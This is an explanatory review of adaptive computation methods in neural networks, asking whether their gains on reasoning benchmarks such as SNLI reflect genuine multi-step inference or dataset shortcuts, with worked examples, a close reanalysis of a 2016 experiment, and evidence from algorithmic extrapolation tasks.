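# Whether gains from adaptive computation on reasoning benchmarks reflect better inference or benchmark-specific shortcuts

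## What adaptive computation is, and why a higher score does not explain itself

Adaptive computation methods let a neural network use different amounts of processing for different inputs. An ordinary network passes every input once through the same stack of layers, so a trivial question gets as much processing as a hard one. An adaptive model repeats some operation on its own intermediate results, and a halting rule, either learned or fixed in advance, determines when it stops and outputs an answer. Each repetition is a step, which researchers count in hops, loops, recursions or tokens, depending on what the model repeats.

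Adaptive models often score higher on reasoning benchmarks than comparable models that take a single step. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, and the score is usually the percentage that the model gets right. In a given case, the extra steps may well raise the score by letting the model work out one thing and use it to work out the next, as a person does on scratch paper. But extra steps can also add right answers in ways that have little to do with reasoning, and the score counts all right answers the same way.

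### Adaptive Computation Time

Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) is the easiest example to understand. It lets a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one input to the next, learn how many times to update that state on each input before moving on. Graves (2016) introduced ACT in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* and reported large gains on artificial tasks such as adding numbers.

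After each update, a small extra unit takes the state as input and outputs a halting probability. The network keeps a running sum of these probabilities and stops at step N, the first step where the sum reaches 1 − ε. Graves set the constant ε to 0.01. Without ε, every input would need at least two steps, because the unit's output never quite reaches 1.

The halting values also serve as weights, which must add up to 1, but their running sum usually exceeds 1. ACT therefore replaces the last halting value with the remainder R, which is 1 minus the sum of the earlier values. The output is the weighted average of the outputs of all N steps, and the state that the network carries forward is an average with the same weights.

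Take halting values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6:

| Step | Halting value | Running sum | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The sum passes 0.99 at step 3, so N = 3. The first two values add up to 0.7, which leaves R = 0.3. The third step gets that weight instead of its own 0.6.

An ACT model takes a weighted average of its steps' outputs, so its answer can differ from the one its last step would give. Suppose the question is yes-or-no, a positive output means yes, and three steps with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 output 2, 1 and −1.5. The last step alone would give no, but the weighted average is 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.45, so the model answers yes. Graves expected the weight to concentrate on one step as training converges, which would make the averaging mostly harmless, but the algorithm does not guarantee this.

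Without a penalty on computation, training would push the network to run for as long as it could. ACT therefore defines a ponder cost, N + R, which is 3.3 in the example. Training minimises the prediction error plus this ponder cost times a penalty τ. Because N changes only by whole numbers, gradient descent cannot act on it directly, so Graves treated N as constant and let training shrink R. Raising the first halting value from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers R to 0.2 and the ponder cost to 3.2. Raising it to 0.5 brings the sum of the halting values to 1 after two steps, and the ponder cost drops to 2.5.

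The experimenter picks τ by hand, and Graves found the network's behaviour quite sensitive to it, so an average step count reflects that choice as well as the difficulty of the problems. The average can also be misleading. When Graves tried penalising the *expected* number of steps, the networks produced a first halting value just under the threshold, then zeros for a while before stopping. The formula gave roughly one step, although the networks took many. The last step had almost no weight in the average, but its output vectors had grown so large that they dominated anyway.

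ACT is still in use. *AdaLoop* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about audio. The model sums halting values up to 1, caps the number of passes at eight and outputs the same kind of weighted mixture. Its halting unit also takes the question as input, so that identifying a language can take fewer passes than comparing two pitches. But choosing a halting rule is still difficult. *RecurTrace* (2026) found that, in a pretrained language model with a repeated block of layers, a penalty on extra loops stopped the model too early and a confidence threshold stopped it too late.

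### Three families of model

Looped models apply the same layers repeatedly to their own internal state, so a network with few layers can act like a deep one. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) traces the family to the Universal Transformer, which combined looping with ACT. A recent example is Ouro, a pair of language models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and four loops. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that they match ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. Ouro's halting rule differs from ACT's. After each loop, an exit gate gives the probability of stopping there if the model has not already stopped. For example, gate values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three loops give exit probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.24, leaving 0.16 for the fourth. The model stops once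 the accumulated probability crosses a threshold. In this example, a threshold of 0.5 stops it after two loops, and a threshold of 0.9 lets it run all four. It answers from the loop where it stopped, without averaging across loops.

Models with latent reasoning tokens work through a sequence of internal vectors before they answer. A language model normally turns its last internal state into a word and then reads that word back in. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method in which the model reads the state itself back in instead. Training starts from written reasoning and replaces it stage by stage, from the front, with these latent tokens. Hao and colleagues tried ending the latent phase with a learned classifier and with a constant number of tokens. The two worked about equally well, so they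 used the constant for simplicity. Coconut's gains therefore come mostly from having extra latent tokens, and provide little evidence about the value of choosing how many to use.

The most widely used family of methods writes its steps out. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that eight worked examples in the prompt were enough for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to set a record on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems. Each step is a written token, which is a word or part of one. There is usually no separate halting unit, and reasoning ends when the model produces the marker that closes it. Current commercial models vary the length of their reasoning on their own. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking*, Claude models determine for each request whether to think before answering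 and how much, and the developer's effort setting is only soft guidance. OpenAI says its reasoning models may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and it offers a "pro" mode that does more model work at the same effort setting. Two scores from one model can therefore come from very different amounts of computation.

The families are more similar than they look. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) treats a chain of thought as a looped model that produces one new token per iteration. The families differ in how much information passes from one step to the next and whether people can read it.

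### What would count as inference

The number of reasoning steps a model takes and its scores can rise together without one causing the other. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model trained with rewards for correct answers, wrote longer responses and performed better as training went on. Longer reasoning may have produced the better answers, or training may have improved the model and lengthened its responses as a side effect, and the curves for length and performance would look the same in either case.

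Tampering with the steps gives more direct evidence. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four open models with the Coconut method, then swapped latent tokens between different questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. One of the models, LLaMA 3 8B, scored 60.9 percent with its own latent tokens and 61.0 percent with another question's. Swapping written chains of thought instead lowered its score from 62.8 to 43.4 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut is a "pseudo-reasoning mechanism", but the swap alone doesn't seem to support so strong a claim. They had fine-tuned the models on logic puzzles, and MMLU mostly tests knowledge, so there may have been little use for the latent tokens. Still, the experiment shows that a model can score respectably even when the content of its latent tokens contributes almost nothing.

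"Reasoning" is a vague word and it is hard to see inside a network, so it helps to define inference by observable behaviour. A model performs inference on a task to the extent that its answers change when an edit to the problem changes the correct answer, and stay the same when it does not. If Ann has three boxes with four pencils in each, changing four to five should change the answer from 12 to 15, while changing Ann to Ben should leave it at 12. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses both kinds of edit, changing one number in a mathematics problem or paraphrasing the whole problem. A model that has memorised the original may still give the old answer after the number changes.

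Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, wrote small edits by hand for ten language datasets, most of which change the correct answer. One edit changes "two" to "three" in a correct description of two dogs in a picture, which makes the description false. Their strictest measure gives credit only if the model gets every version of an item right, but even on plain accuracy, models did up to 25 percent worse than on the original test sets. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) formalises the other requirement, that a prediction should not change when only irrelevant parts of the input do. A test needs both kinds of edit, because a model that never changes its answer passes any test made only of irrelevant edits, and a model that changes its answer after every edit does very well on relevant edits to yes-or-no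 questions.

In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) had seven language models write out their reasoning on edited problems from FOLIO, a set of logic problems in plain English. Single edits that kept the correct answer moved accuracy by less than six points in either direction. Edits that changed the correct answer lowered the accuracy of the largest model, Gemma3-27B, by 23 points, and on 28 percent of these problems it gave the original problem's answer. Some of those matches are probably ordinary mistakes, since FOLIO has only three possible answers and a wrong guess will often match the original one. Average accuracy can also hide changes on individual problems. After one answer-preserving edit, Gemma3-27B's accuracy rose only from 81.2 to 82.1 percent, but 16 percent of the edited problems switched between right and wrong.

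Passing such tests does not prove that a model is making inferences, although failing them can show that it is not. As Gardner and colleagues point out, nobody can write out every nearby variant of a problem, so a model may solve every variant that someone tried and still fail on another.

### Shortcuts, and where a test set comes from

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer on one dataset but not when the same task is presented without that pattern. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the shapes in those positions, but did no better than chance once the shapes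 moved, because it had learned location. A rule based on shape would also have worked on pictures with the original positions, and so would a rule that counted white pixels, because the moons were smaller.

The first test in that example was in-distribution, meaning that its items came from the same source as the training items and were sampled in the same way. The second was out-of-distribution, meaning that its items differed from the training items in a specified way. The shortcuts that such a test can expose depend on what changed. Moving the shapes exposes a rule based on location, but a rule based on counting pixels fails only when the sizes vary. An out-of-distribution failure also does not always reveal a shortcut. A model that learned on two-step problems may fail at ten steps simply because small errors accumulate.

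Standard benchmarks usually split one collection of items at random into training and test sets, which makes the test in-distribution. Gains on such a test are therefore measured on items where shortcuts work.

### Three explanations of a gain

A higher score may reflect better inference. The extra steps may let the model combine information that it cannot combine in a single step, such as two facts that answer a question only when used together. If so, the gain should also appear on new problems of the same kind and come mainly from problems that require combining information.

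Another possible explanation is that the extra steps help the model pick up patterns that happen to accompany the right answers in the dataset. If so, the gain should shrink or vanish once those patterns are removed.

The remaining explanation is that the higher score comes from a by-product of adaptive computation. Training over several steps changes what the network learns, averaging several outputs smooths out errors, and more processing of any kind may help. If one of these explains the gain, a comparison model with the same advantage but no adaptive steps should improve about as much.

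Zhu, Wang and colleagues describe a mechanism in looped models that can produce a gain of this last sort. Once the exit gate favours the late loops, those loops receive more of the training signal and improve, which increases their share further, until the model always runs the maximum number of loops. (Ouro's training objective contains a term to prevent this.) In a model where that had happened, the last loop would outscore the first partly because the first had received less of the training signal.

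All three explanations can apply to the same result. A gain of six points might include two points from items that need two facts, three from a telltale word that a single step tended to miss, and one from averaging. In *Learning to Reason with Adaptive Computation*, Neumann, Stenetorp and Riedel (2016) applied ACT to pairs of sentences. They attributed one rise in accuracy to averaging and a plateau to how the dataset was created. The shares may be hard to separate, because a shortcut, such as spotting a suspicious overlap between two sentences, can itself require two steps.

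## The 2016 experiment in which accuracy stopped rising after four steps

In 2016, the year Graves published ACT, Neumann and colleagues built a model for sentence pairs that repeated an attention step over the two sentences until a halting unit stopped it, after five steps on average. The model scored higher with the halting unit than when they made it stop after two, four or eight steps, and its accuracy hardly changed between four steps and twenty. They concluded that a model should adapt the number of steps to each example. Later models score much higher, but the experiment is small enough to check each part separately, and later work on the same dataset is relevant to their explanation of the plateau.

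### Sentence pairs written from photo captions

The task is natural language inference, also called recognising textual entailment. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise does neither.

Neumann and colleagues motivated their design with an example in which the premise describes an elderly man at a bus stop sheltering from a thunderstorm under an umbrella, and the hypothesis describes an old man with a closed umbrella sheltering under the bus stop. They argued that to see the contradiction, a reader first establishes that there is a man with an umbrella, then that the weather is bad, then that he is sheltering from it, and only then that a closed umbrella does not fit.

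They trained and tested the model on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains about 570,000 sentence pairs. To build it, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*) showed photo captions, without the photos, to about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each caption served as a premise, and the worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In the instructions' example, the caption was about two dogs running through a field, and the three sentences said that there are animals outdoors, that some puppies are running to catch a stick and that the pets are sitting on a couch.

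Four more people then labelled each test pair, and Bowman and colleagues kept any label that at least three of the five people had chosen. Individual labels matched the majority 89 percent of the time. Researchers normally discard the few pairs without a majority, which leaves 9,824 test pairs.

### One inference step

The model's first stage comes from *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016). The network in that paper, Decomposable Attention, represents each word as a vector. For each hypothesis word, it scores how well every premise word matches, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the premise vectors. It attaches that average to the hypothesis word as its closest counterpart in the premise. It then does the same for each premise word, using the hypothesis vectors.

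Parikh and colleagues then compared each word with its counterpart, added up the results and classified the pair, all in a single pass. Neumann and colleagues replaced this ending with a loop that they took from *Iterative Alternating Neural Attention for Machine Reading* (2016), which describes a model for answering questions about documents. One trip round the loop is one step, or hop. It updates a state s, a vector of 200 numbers that carries information from one step to the next:

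1. The model uses the old state to compute a weight for each hypothesis word. The weights are softmax(h · (W s + b)), where h is the word's vector, W and b are learned, and softmax makes the weights positive and their sum 1. The weighted average of the hypothesis vectors is q.
2. It uses the old state and q together to weight the premise words in the same way, which gives an average d.
3. Two small gating networks scale the entries of q and d, so that the model can ignore parts of either.
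4. A recurrent unit combines the result with the old state to produce the new state, and ACT either stops or runs another step.

In the umbrella example, one step could put most of its weight on "umbrella" in both sentences, and a later step could shift that weight to "closed" and "shelter".

The 2016 model ignores word order because it treats the words as an unordered collection of vectors, and its sums are the same in any order. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, built test pairs whose labels depend on word order. For example, the premise "the woman is more cheerful than the man" entails an identical hypothesis but contradicts "the man is more cheerful than the woman". Both hypotheses contain the same words, so the 2016 model must give them the same label, however many steps it takes.

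### The scores

| Model | Test accuracy (%) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word features | 78.2 | not given |
| Decomposable Attention, as Parikh and colleagues reported it | 86.3 | 380,000 |
| Decomposable Attention, as Neumann and colleagues reimplemented it | 83.8 | 380,000 |
| Adaptive model, five steps on average | 82.7 | 990,000 |
| Adaptive model stopped after two steps | 76.2 | 990,000 |
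| Adaptive model stopped after four steps | 81.7 | 990,000 |
| Adaptive model stopped after eight steps | 81.0 | 990,000 |

Neumann and colleagues plotted validation accuracy against the number of steps. Accuracy was clearly lower with one step than with several, and it was similar from 4 to 20 steps. It was slightly higher when ACT decided where to stop. They argued that since the exact number of steps mattered so little, it was better to learn it from the data.

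The plateau after four steps could equally support fixing the number of steps at four and removing the halting unit. The search over training settings covered four values for the penalty on extra steps, and the strongest penalty gave the best validation accuracy. This also hints that long runs added little accuracy.

### Problems with the comparison

Neumann and colleagues got all the fixed-step scores from one trained adaptive model, which they halted early or late at test time. That model averaged five steps and very rarely took only one, so training put little pressure on it to produce a good answer after two. The 76.2 percent score, which is below logistic regression, shows that this model does badly when halted early. A model trained to finish in two steps might have done much better.

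A later experiment suggests that it would have. Liu, Duh and Gao (2018), in *Stochastic Answer Networks for Natural Language Inference*, separately trained a single-step model and a five-step model with the same lower layers. On SNLI's development set, the single-step model scored 88.32 percent and the five-step model 88.73. Their model differs from the 2016 one in several ways, including its use of word order, so the results aren't directly comparable. But a gap of only 0.4 points between one step and five makes it doubtful that the 5.5-point gap between two steps and four in the 2016 table comes mostly from more reasoning. The same comparison on SciTail, a set of sentence pairs from science questions, gave 85.46 and 89.35 percent, so the small gap may have more to do with SNLI than with multi-step models in general.

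ACT's averaging also gives the adaptive score an advantage, unrelated to choosing when to stop, over the halted versions, which apparently answered from their last state alone. Neumann and colleagues credited this averaging with the uptick on the validation curve.

Neumann and colleagues got 83.8 percent from the single-pass baseline, Decomposable Attention, and could not reproduce the 86.3 percent that Parikh and colleagues had reported, even after corresponding with them. Neumann's team argued that the discrepancy did not matter much because their aim was to show that adaptive computation is useful. But even at 83.8 percent, the baseline beat the adaptive model, with well under half the parameters and no repeated steps. The loop may have discarded useful information, because it passes on only a few weighted averages, while Decomposable Attention compares every word with its counterpart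 and adds up all the comparisons. Parikh and colleagues had concluded that, at least for this task, comparing pairs of words matters more than representing whole sentences.

### How much of the lead could be chance

The adaptive model leads the four-step version by 1.0 point, or about 98 of the 9,824 test pairs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for judging such a lead. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is √(0.827 × 0.173 / 9,824), or 0.382 points, for the adaptive model and 0.390 points for the four-step version. The standard error of the difference is √(0.382² + 0.390²) = 0.55 points, so the lead is about 1.8 standard errors. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 2.1 points and just includes zero.

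The same calculation for the other gaps in the table gives:

| Comparison | Gap (points) | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps over two | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Adaptive over eight steps | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Single-pass baseline over adaptive | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Adaptive over four steps | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Four steps over eight | 0.7 | 1.3 |

So the evidence that the single-pass baseline beats the adaptive model is slightly stronger than the evidence that adaptive stopping beats four steps.

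These figures are rough because the formula treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions. Both versions answered the same questions and probably found many of the same ones hard. A paired analysis accounts for this by using the difference on each question. If the correlation between the two versions' results were 0.5, for example, the standard error would fall to 0.39 points and the lead would be 2.6 standard errors. The real correlation could be higher, since both versions are the same network halted at different points, but it can't be calculated from the published totals.

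Two other problems make the lead less certain. First, SNLI's pairs are not independent, because they come in groups that share a caption. Miller found that correcting for such groups made the standard error 1.1 to 3 times as large on three other benchmarks. Second, the formula accounts only for the choice of test questions, not for variation between training runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example in which a paired difference went from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors when predictions were averaged over five consecutive training checkpoints. My reading of the 2016 table would change little either way, because even a real lead of one point could come from the averaging.

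### The authors' explanation of the plateau

Neumann and colleagues suspected that accuracy stopped rising because workers had a financial incentive to write the minimal hypothesis that would do. They argued that the hypothesis therefore often differs little from the premise, and that simple counts of shared words can reveal the label. Repeated attention would then improve accuracy very little.

Word overlap does give some information about a pair's label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports that the premise contained every word of the hypothesis in 8.8 percent of entailments and only 0.2 percent of other pairs. Among the 1,000 SNLI pairs that Dasgupta and colleagues ranked highest for overlap, only 8.5 percent were contradictions, compared with a third of the whole dataset. Trained models learn this pattern too.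 For *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022), Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on MultiNLI, which is similar to SNLI but has more varied texts, and then tested it on SNLI. On pairs with full overlap, it got 99.7 percent of the entailments right but only 13.3 percent of the rest.

Such pairs are rare, however. In Dasgupta and colleagues' ranking, the share of contradictions was already back up to 24.8 percent among the top 10,000 pairs, which are less than 2 percent of the dataset. Bowman and colleagues had tested this more directly in 2015. Their logistic regression scored only 50.4 percent from overlap and sentence length alone, compared with about 33 percent for guessing, and reached 78.2 percent when they added features for particular words and word combinations.

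It is also doubtful that workers mostly made minimal edits. Bowman and colleagues let them write entirely new sentences, and the suggested contradiction about pets on a couch shares almost no words with its caption. Having people edit existing sentences can produce cleaner data. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (2020) reports that starting from a ready-made sentence largely removed the strong link between negation and contradiction found in MultiNLI.

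### Labels that a classifier can guess without the premise

Researchers found a larger problem with SNLI two years after the experiment, when they trained hypothesis-only classifiers on the usual labels but gave them only the second sentence of each pair. Nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise they haven't seen, so any accuracy well above guessing must come from patterns in how people wrote the hypotheses.

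Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of adjacent words. It scored 67.0 percent on SNLI's test set, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a neural network on ten inference datasets. It did better than always choosing the most common label on six, with the largest margin on SNLI, where it scored 69.0 percent.

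Both groups found words that helped predict a sentence's label. In Poliak and colleagues' analysis, all 52 hypotheses with the word "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88 percent of those with "sleeping". The captions mostly describe people doing things, so a worker who needed a false sentence could write that the people were sleeping. True sentences tended to use general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", both of which appear in the example that Bowman and colleagues gave the workers. Neutral sentences tended to be longer, often because the worker had added a purpose or a reason.

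Payment may have encouraged these habits, but they also appear without it. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave essentially the same instructions to three language models. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored between 86 and 96 percent on the resulting datasets, compared with 72 percent for the same type of classifier on SNLI. The instructions themselves seem to lead to formulaic sentences.

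Neumann and colleagues were right to suspect the dataset, but word overlap was probably not the main problem. A classifier that never receives the premise cannot measure overlap, and it still labels two thirds of the test set correctly. A model could label those pairs without comparing the sentences.

### Whether this model used the shortcuts

Gururangan and colleagues did not test the 2016 model, but they did test Decomposable Attention, the network that Neumann and colleagues had extended to build it. They called a test pair easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard if it did not, then scored Decomposable Attention and two other full models on each group. Decomposable Attention scored 92.4 percent on the easy pairs and 69.4 percent on the hard ones. A version trained without premises did about as well as their simpler classifier, so this architecture can learn the words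 that give away the label.

The adaptive model shares its first stage and training data, so I would expect it to have learned the same cues. That would help explain the plateau, because spotting "Nobody" should not take even four steps. But the model also ignores word order, which could cause a plateau too, since no number of steps can recover information that never reached the loop. Separate scores for easy and hard pairs at each step count would help. If accuracy on the hard pairs kept improving after four steps while accuracy on the easy ones stayed flat, the overall curve would be hiding a benefit. Even that result would need careful interpretation because, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, removing the easy pairs can leave other patterns behind.

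A model can also learn from a dataset full of shortcuts and still use the premise. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on SNLI. It scored 70 percent from hypotheses alone and 91 percent from full pairs. They then rewrote the premises of 300 test pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-count model had labelled correctly, to change the correct label without changing the hypothesis. RoBERTa got about 73 percent of the rewritten pairs right, but only 42 percent of those that went from neutral to entailment. A larger follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that reliance on shortcuts varies with the task and the data.

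The word-count model scored 16 percent on the same rewritten pairs even though it received both sentences, partly because many of the pairs were selected for it having got the originals right. The 2016 model was more capable than a word counter but much weaker than RoBERTa, which had learned from a large amount of text before it was trained on SNLI. The 2016 model's score on the rewritten pairs could fall almost anywhere between 16 and 73 percent, and its accuracy on the ordinary test set doesn't narrow that range.

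## The case that extra steps produce better inference

The theory of computation gives a reason to expect extra steps to help inference. In some problems, each operation needs the result of the one before, and a network with few layers may run out of layers before finishing. Repeating a layer removes that limit without adding parameters. The clearest evidence comes from artificial problems, because researchers know how many operations each answer takes and can make the problems longer.

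### Problems that need operations in sequence

The parity problem is to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A simple way to solve it is to read the string one bit at a time and flip a switch, initially off, at each 1. For 1011, the switch goes on, stays on, goes off and goes on again, so the number of 1s is odd. The same small operation works on strings of any length. Graves pointed out that the problem is harder for a shallow network that receives the whole string at once, because the number of possible strings doubles with every extra bit.

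But a network can compute parity in two layers for strings of any length, if the first layer is as wide as the string is long. Suppose the first layer has one unit for each number k, which outputs 1 if the string contains at least k ones. The second layer adds the first unit's output, subtracts the second's, adds the third's and so on, which gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 for three ones and 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 for four. A shallow network that fails at parity may therefore have failed only to learn this solution, and repetition may help by allowing a solution that is easier to learn.

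A better example is working out whether a route leads from one place to another, given a list of one-way connections between places. A layer can join routes in pairs, so that if A connects to B and B connects to C, it finds that A reaches C. The first round of joining finds all routes of up to two links, the second up to four, and the third up to eight. Each round needs the results of the last one, but because the maximum length doubles every time, a route of 1,000 links takes only ten rounds.

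A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is a stack of layers that each update every position in the input at once. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer can carry out this doubling procedure on n places by repeating a block of two layers about log₂ n times. A transformer with a fixed number of layers is no more powerful than a type of constant-depth circuit (the class TC⁰), and most computer scientists believe, though it is unproven, that such circuits cannot solve the problem for every n. Extra width does not help unless it grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the input.

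The theorem is about inputs of unlimited size, though, and benchmark questions are short. By the same construction, 32 ordinary layers are enough for 128 places, and 80 are enough for about two billion. (The construction is impractical because it also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, or about two million for 128 places.) The theory therefore does not show that a large language model has too few layers to follow the chains in an ordinary benchmark question. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) adds that such results concern the worst case. In its example, a solver can fill in many blanks of an easy Sudoku independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on the others. Typical instances of a hard problem may have parallel solutions, or approximate ones that are good enough.

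A transformer that can represent a procedure may not learn it. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites earlier work in which transformers had more trouble learning this task as the graphs grew.

Merrill and Sabharwal tested whether transformers can learn a harder relative of parity. The network receives a sequence of shuffles of five objects and has to give their combined effect after each one. Order matters, so counting does not work. They trained ordinary transformers of 6 to 24 layers and recorded how far into the sequence the best run at each depth stayed at least 95 percent accurate. Their fitted line gives about 23 shuffles for 6 layers and about 310 for 24. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven shuffles. The experiment supports the value of depth in general, but none of these networks repeated a layer, so it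 supports looping only if repeated layers can replace separate ones.

### Repeated layers in place of separate ones

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues compared a looped model with two controls. The first had the same layers, and therefore the same number of parameters, but applied them only once. The second had a separate layer for each layer application in the looped model, so it used the same amount of computation but had many more parameters.

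They used three tasks. The first was adding up to 32 three-digit numbers. The second was a chain task on a string of 256 letters, where the model finds the previous occurrence of the current letter, moves to the letter after it, and repeats. The third consisted of symbolic arithmetic problems in which quantities depend on other quantities, with answers from 0 to 6. Accuracy in percent was:

| Task | One layer, used once | One layer, repeated | Separate layers, same depth |
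|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 0.0 | 99.6 (12 loops) | 100.0 |
| Following 32 links | 49.0 | 99.5 (6 loops) | 99.6 |
| Symbolic arithmetic | 24.5 | 73.2 (8 loops) | 73.2 |

On these tasks, almost all of the benefit of a deep network came from its depth rather than from having different parameters in each layer. On symbolic arithmetic, accuracy rose from 24.5 percent with one loop to 52.3 with two, 69.9 with four and 73.2 with eight. The researchers trained a separate model for each number of loops. This avoids the main weakness of the 2016 sentence-pair experiment, in which Neumann and colleagues halted a single trained model early.

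However, every input got the same number of loops. The results therefore support repeated computation but don't show whether a model benefits from adjusting the number of loops to each input. The results also give no reason to prefer looping when parameters are plentiful, because the separate-layer network did equally well.

### Graves's artificial tasks

Graves tested adaptive computation time (ACT) on four artificial tasks in 2016. Three of them packed a sequential problem into single input vectors, so a network had to take several steps to unpack it. Because he generated the examples at random during training, there was no fixed dataset to memorise and no annotator to leave clues to the answers. An example counted as correct only if the whole output was right.

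In the parity task, each input had 64 positions, some or all of which held a bit (1 or −1), and the network had to say whether the number of ones was odd. Without adaptive computation time (ACT), the network got almost 40 percent of the examples wrong, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With ACT and a time penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5 percent. In the more successful networks, the number of steps grew roughly in line with the number of bits.

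The logic task applied up to ten logic gates in a row, each taking earlier results as input. The error fell from about 20 percent to almost zero. ACT networks added numbers of up to five digits perfectly at every penalty Graves tried, and the most efficient ones took about one extra step per digit, as in long addition by hand. The error in sorting up to 15 numbers fell less, from about 12 percent to 6, and the best networks needed roughly nine times as much computation.

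The match between steps and difficulty is suggestive but imperfect, since some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single logic gate. In the parity comparison, the network without ACT had one hidden layer and took one step, so the result shows that many steps beat one, but not whether the learned halting rule contributed anything. That requires a comparison with fixed-step versions of ACT, which later researchers tested. Graves also tried ACT on predicting the next character of Wikipedia text, and error rates were about the same with and without it.

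### From small problems to large ones

A network that has learned a repeatable procedure should solve larger problems than it trained on when given more steps. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) tested this on prefix sums, where each output bit is the parity of the input bits up to that point. Each step was one pass through a repeated block of four layers. They trained networks on 32-bit strings and tested them on longer ones.

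At a depth of 44 layers, the recurrent network solved 31 percent of the 40-bit strings and an ordinary network solved 25 percent. With more iterations, the recurrent networks solved more than 90 percent, while the ordinary networks could not use extra time. The output bits settled in order from the start of the string, much as in a simple program. The effect was smaller on mazes. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13 × 13 mazes, and five more iterations raised that to over 70 percent.

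When a model trained on small mazes solves larger ones by running more steps, that is stronger evidence of better inference than a higher score on a standard test. The weights stay the same and only the number of steps changes, so a difference in parameters or training cannot explain the improvement. Answers memorised from small mazes are also of little use in large ones.

However, the early networks' accuracy collapsed after too many iterations. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this overthinking and made two changes to prevent it. They fed the original problem back in at every iteration so that the network could not lose it, and they trained the network to improve on partial solutions from random points in its own run so that it could not rely on counting iterations.

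With both changes, networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 97 percent of 512-bit strings, while the older design solved none. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved 97 percent of 59 × 59 mazes and 74 percent of 201 × 201 mazes, and most failures on the largest mazes had a single wrong pixel. These networks needed no halting rule because their answers stayed stable once found. When Bansal and colleagues instead tried a training loss that penalised long runs, the networks solved only 72 percent of the 512-bit strings and none of the 59 × 59 mazes. ACT's ponder cost has a different form, but it also rewards short runs, so it might hurt this kind of extrapolation too.

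Bansal and colleagues also interfered with running networks. In one test, they let a network finish processing a string, flipped one input bit and let it continue. The network corrected its output, taking longer when the bit was near the start, where it affected more of the answer. In another, they replaced the network's internal state for one maze with that of another, and the network returned to the solution of the maze in its input. Both results fit the definition of inference used so far, because the answer changed to match the problem in the input.

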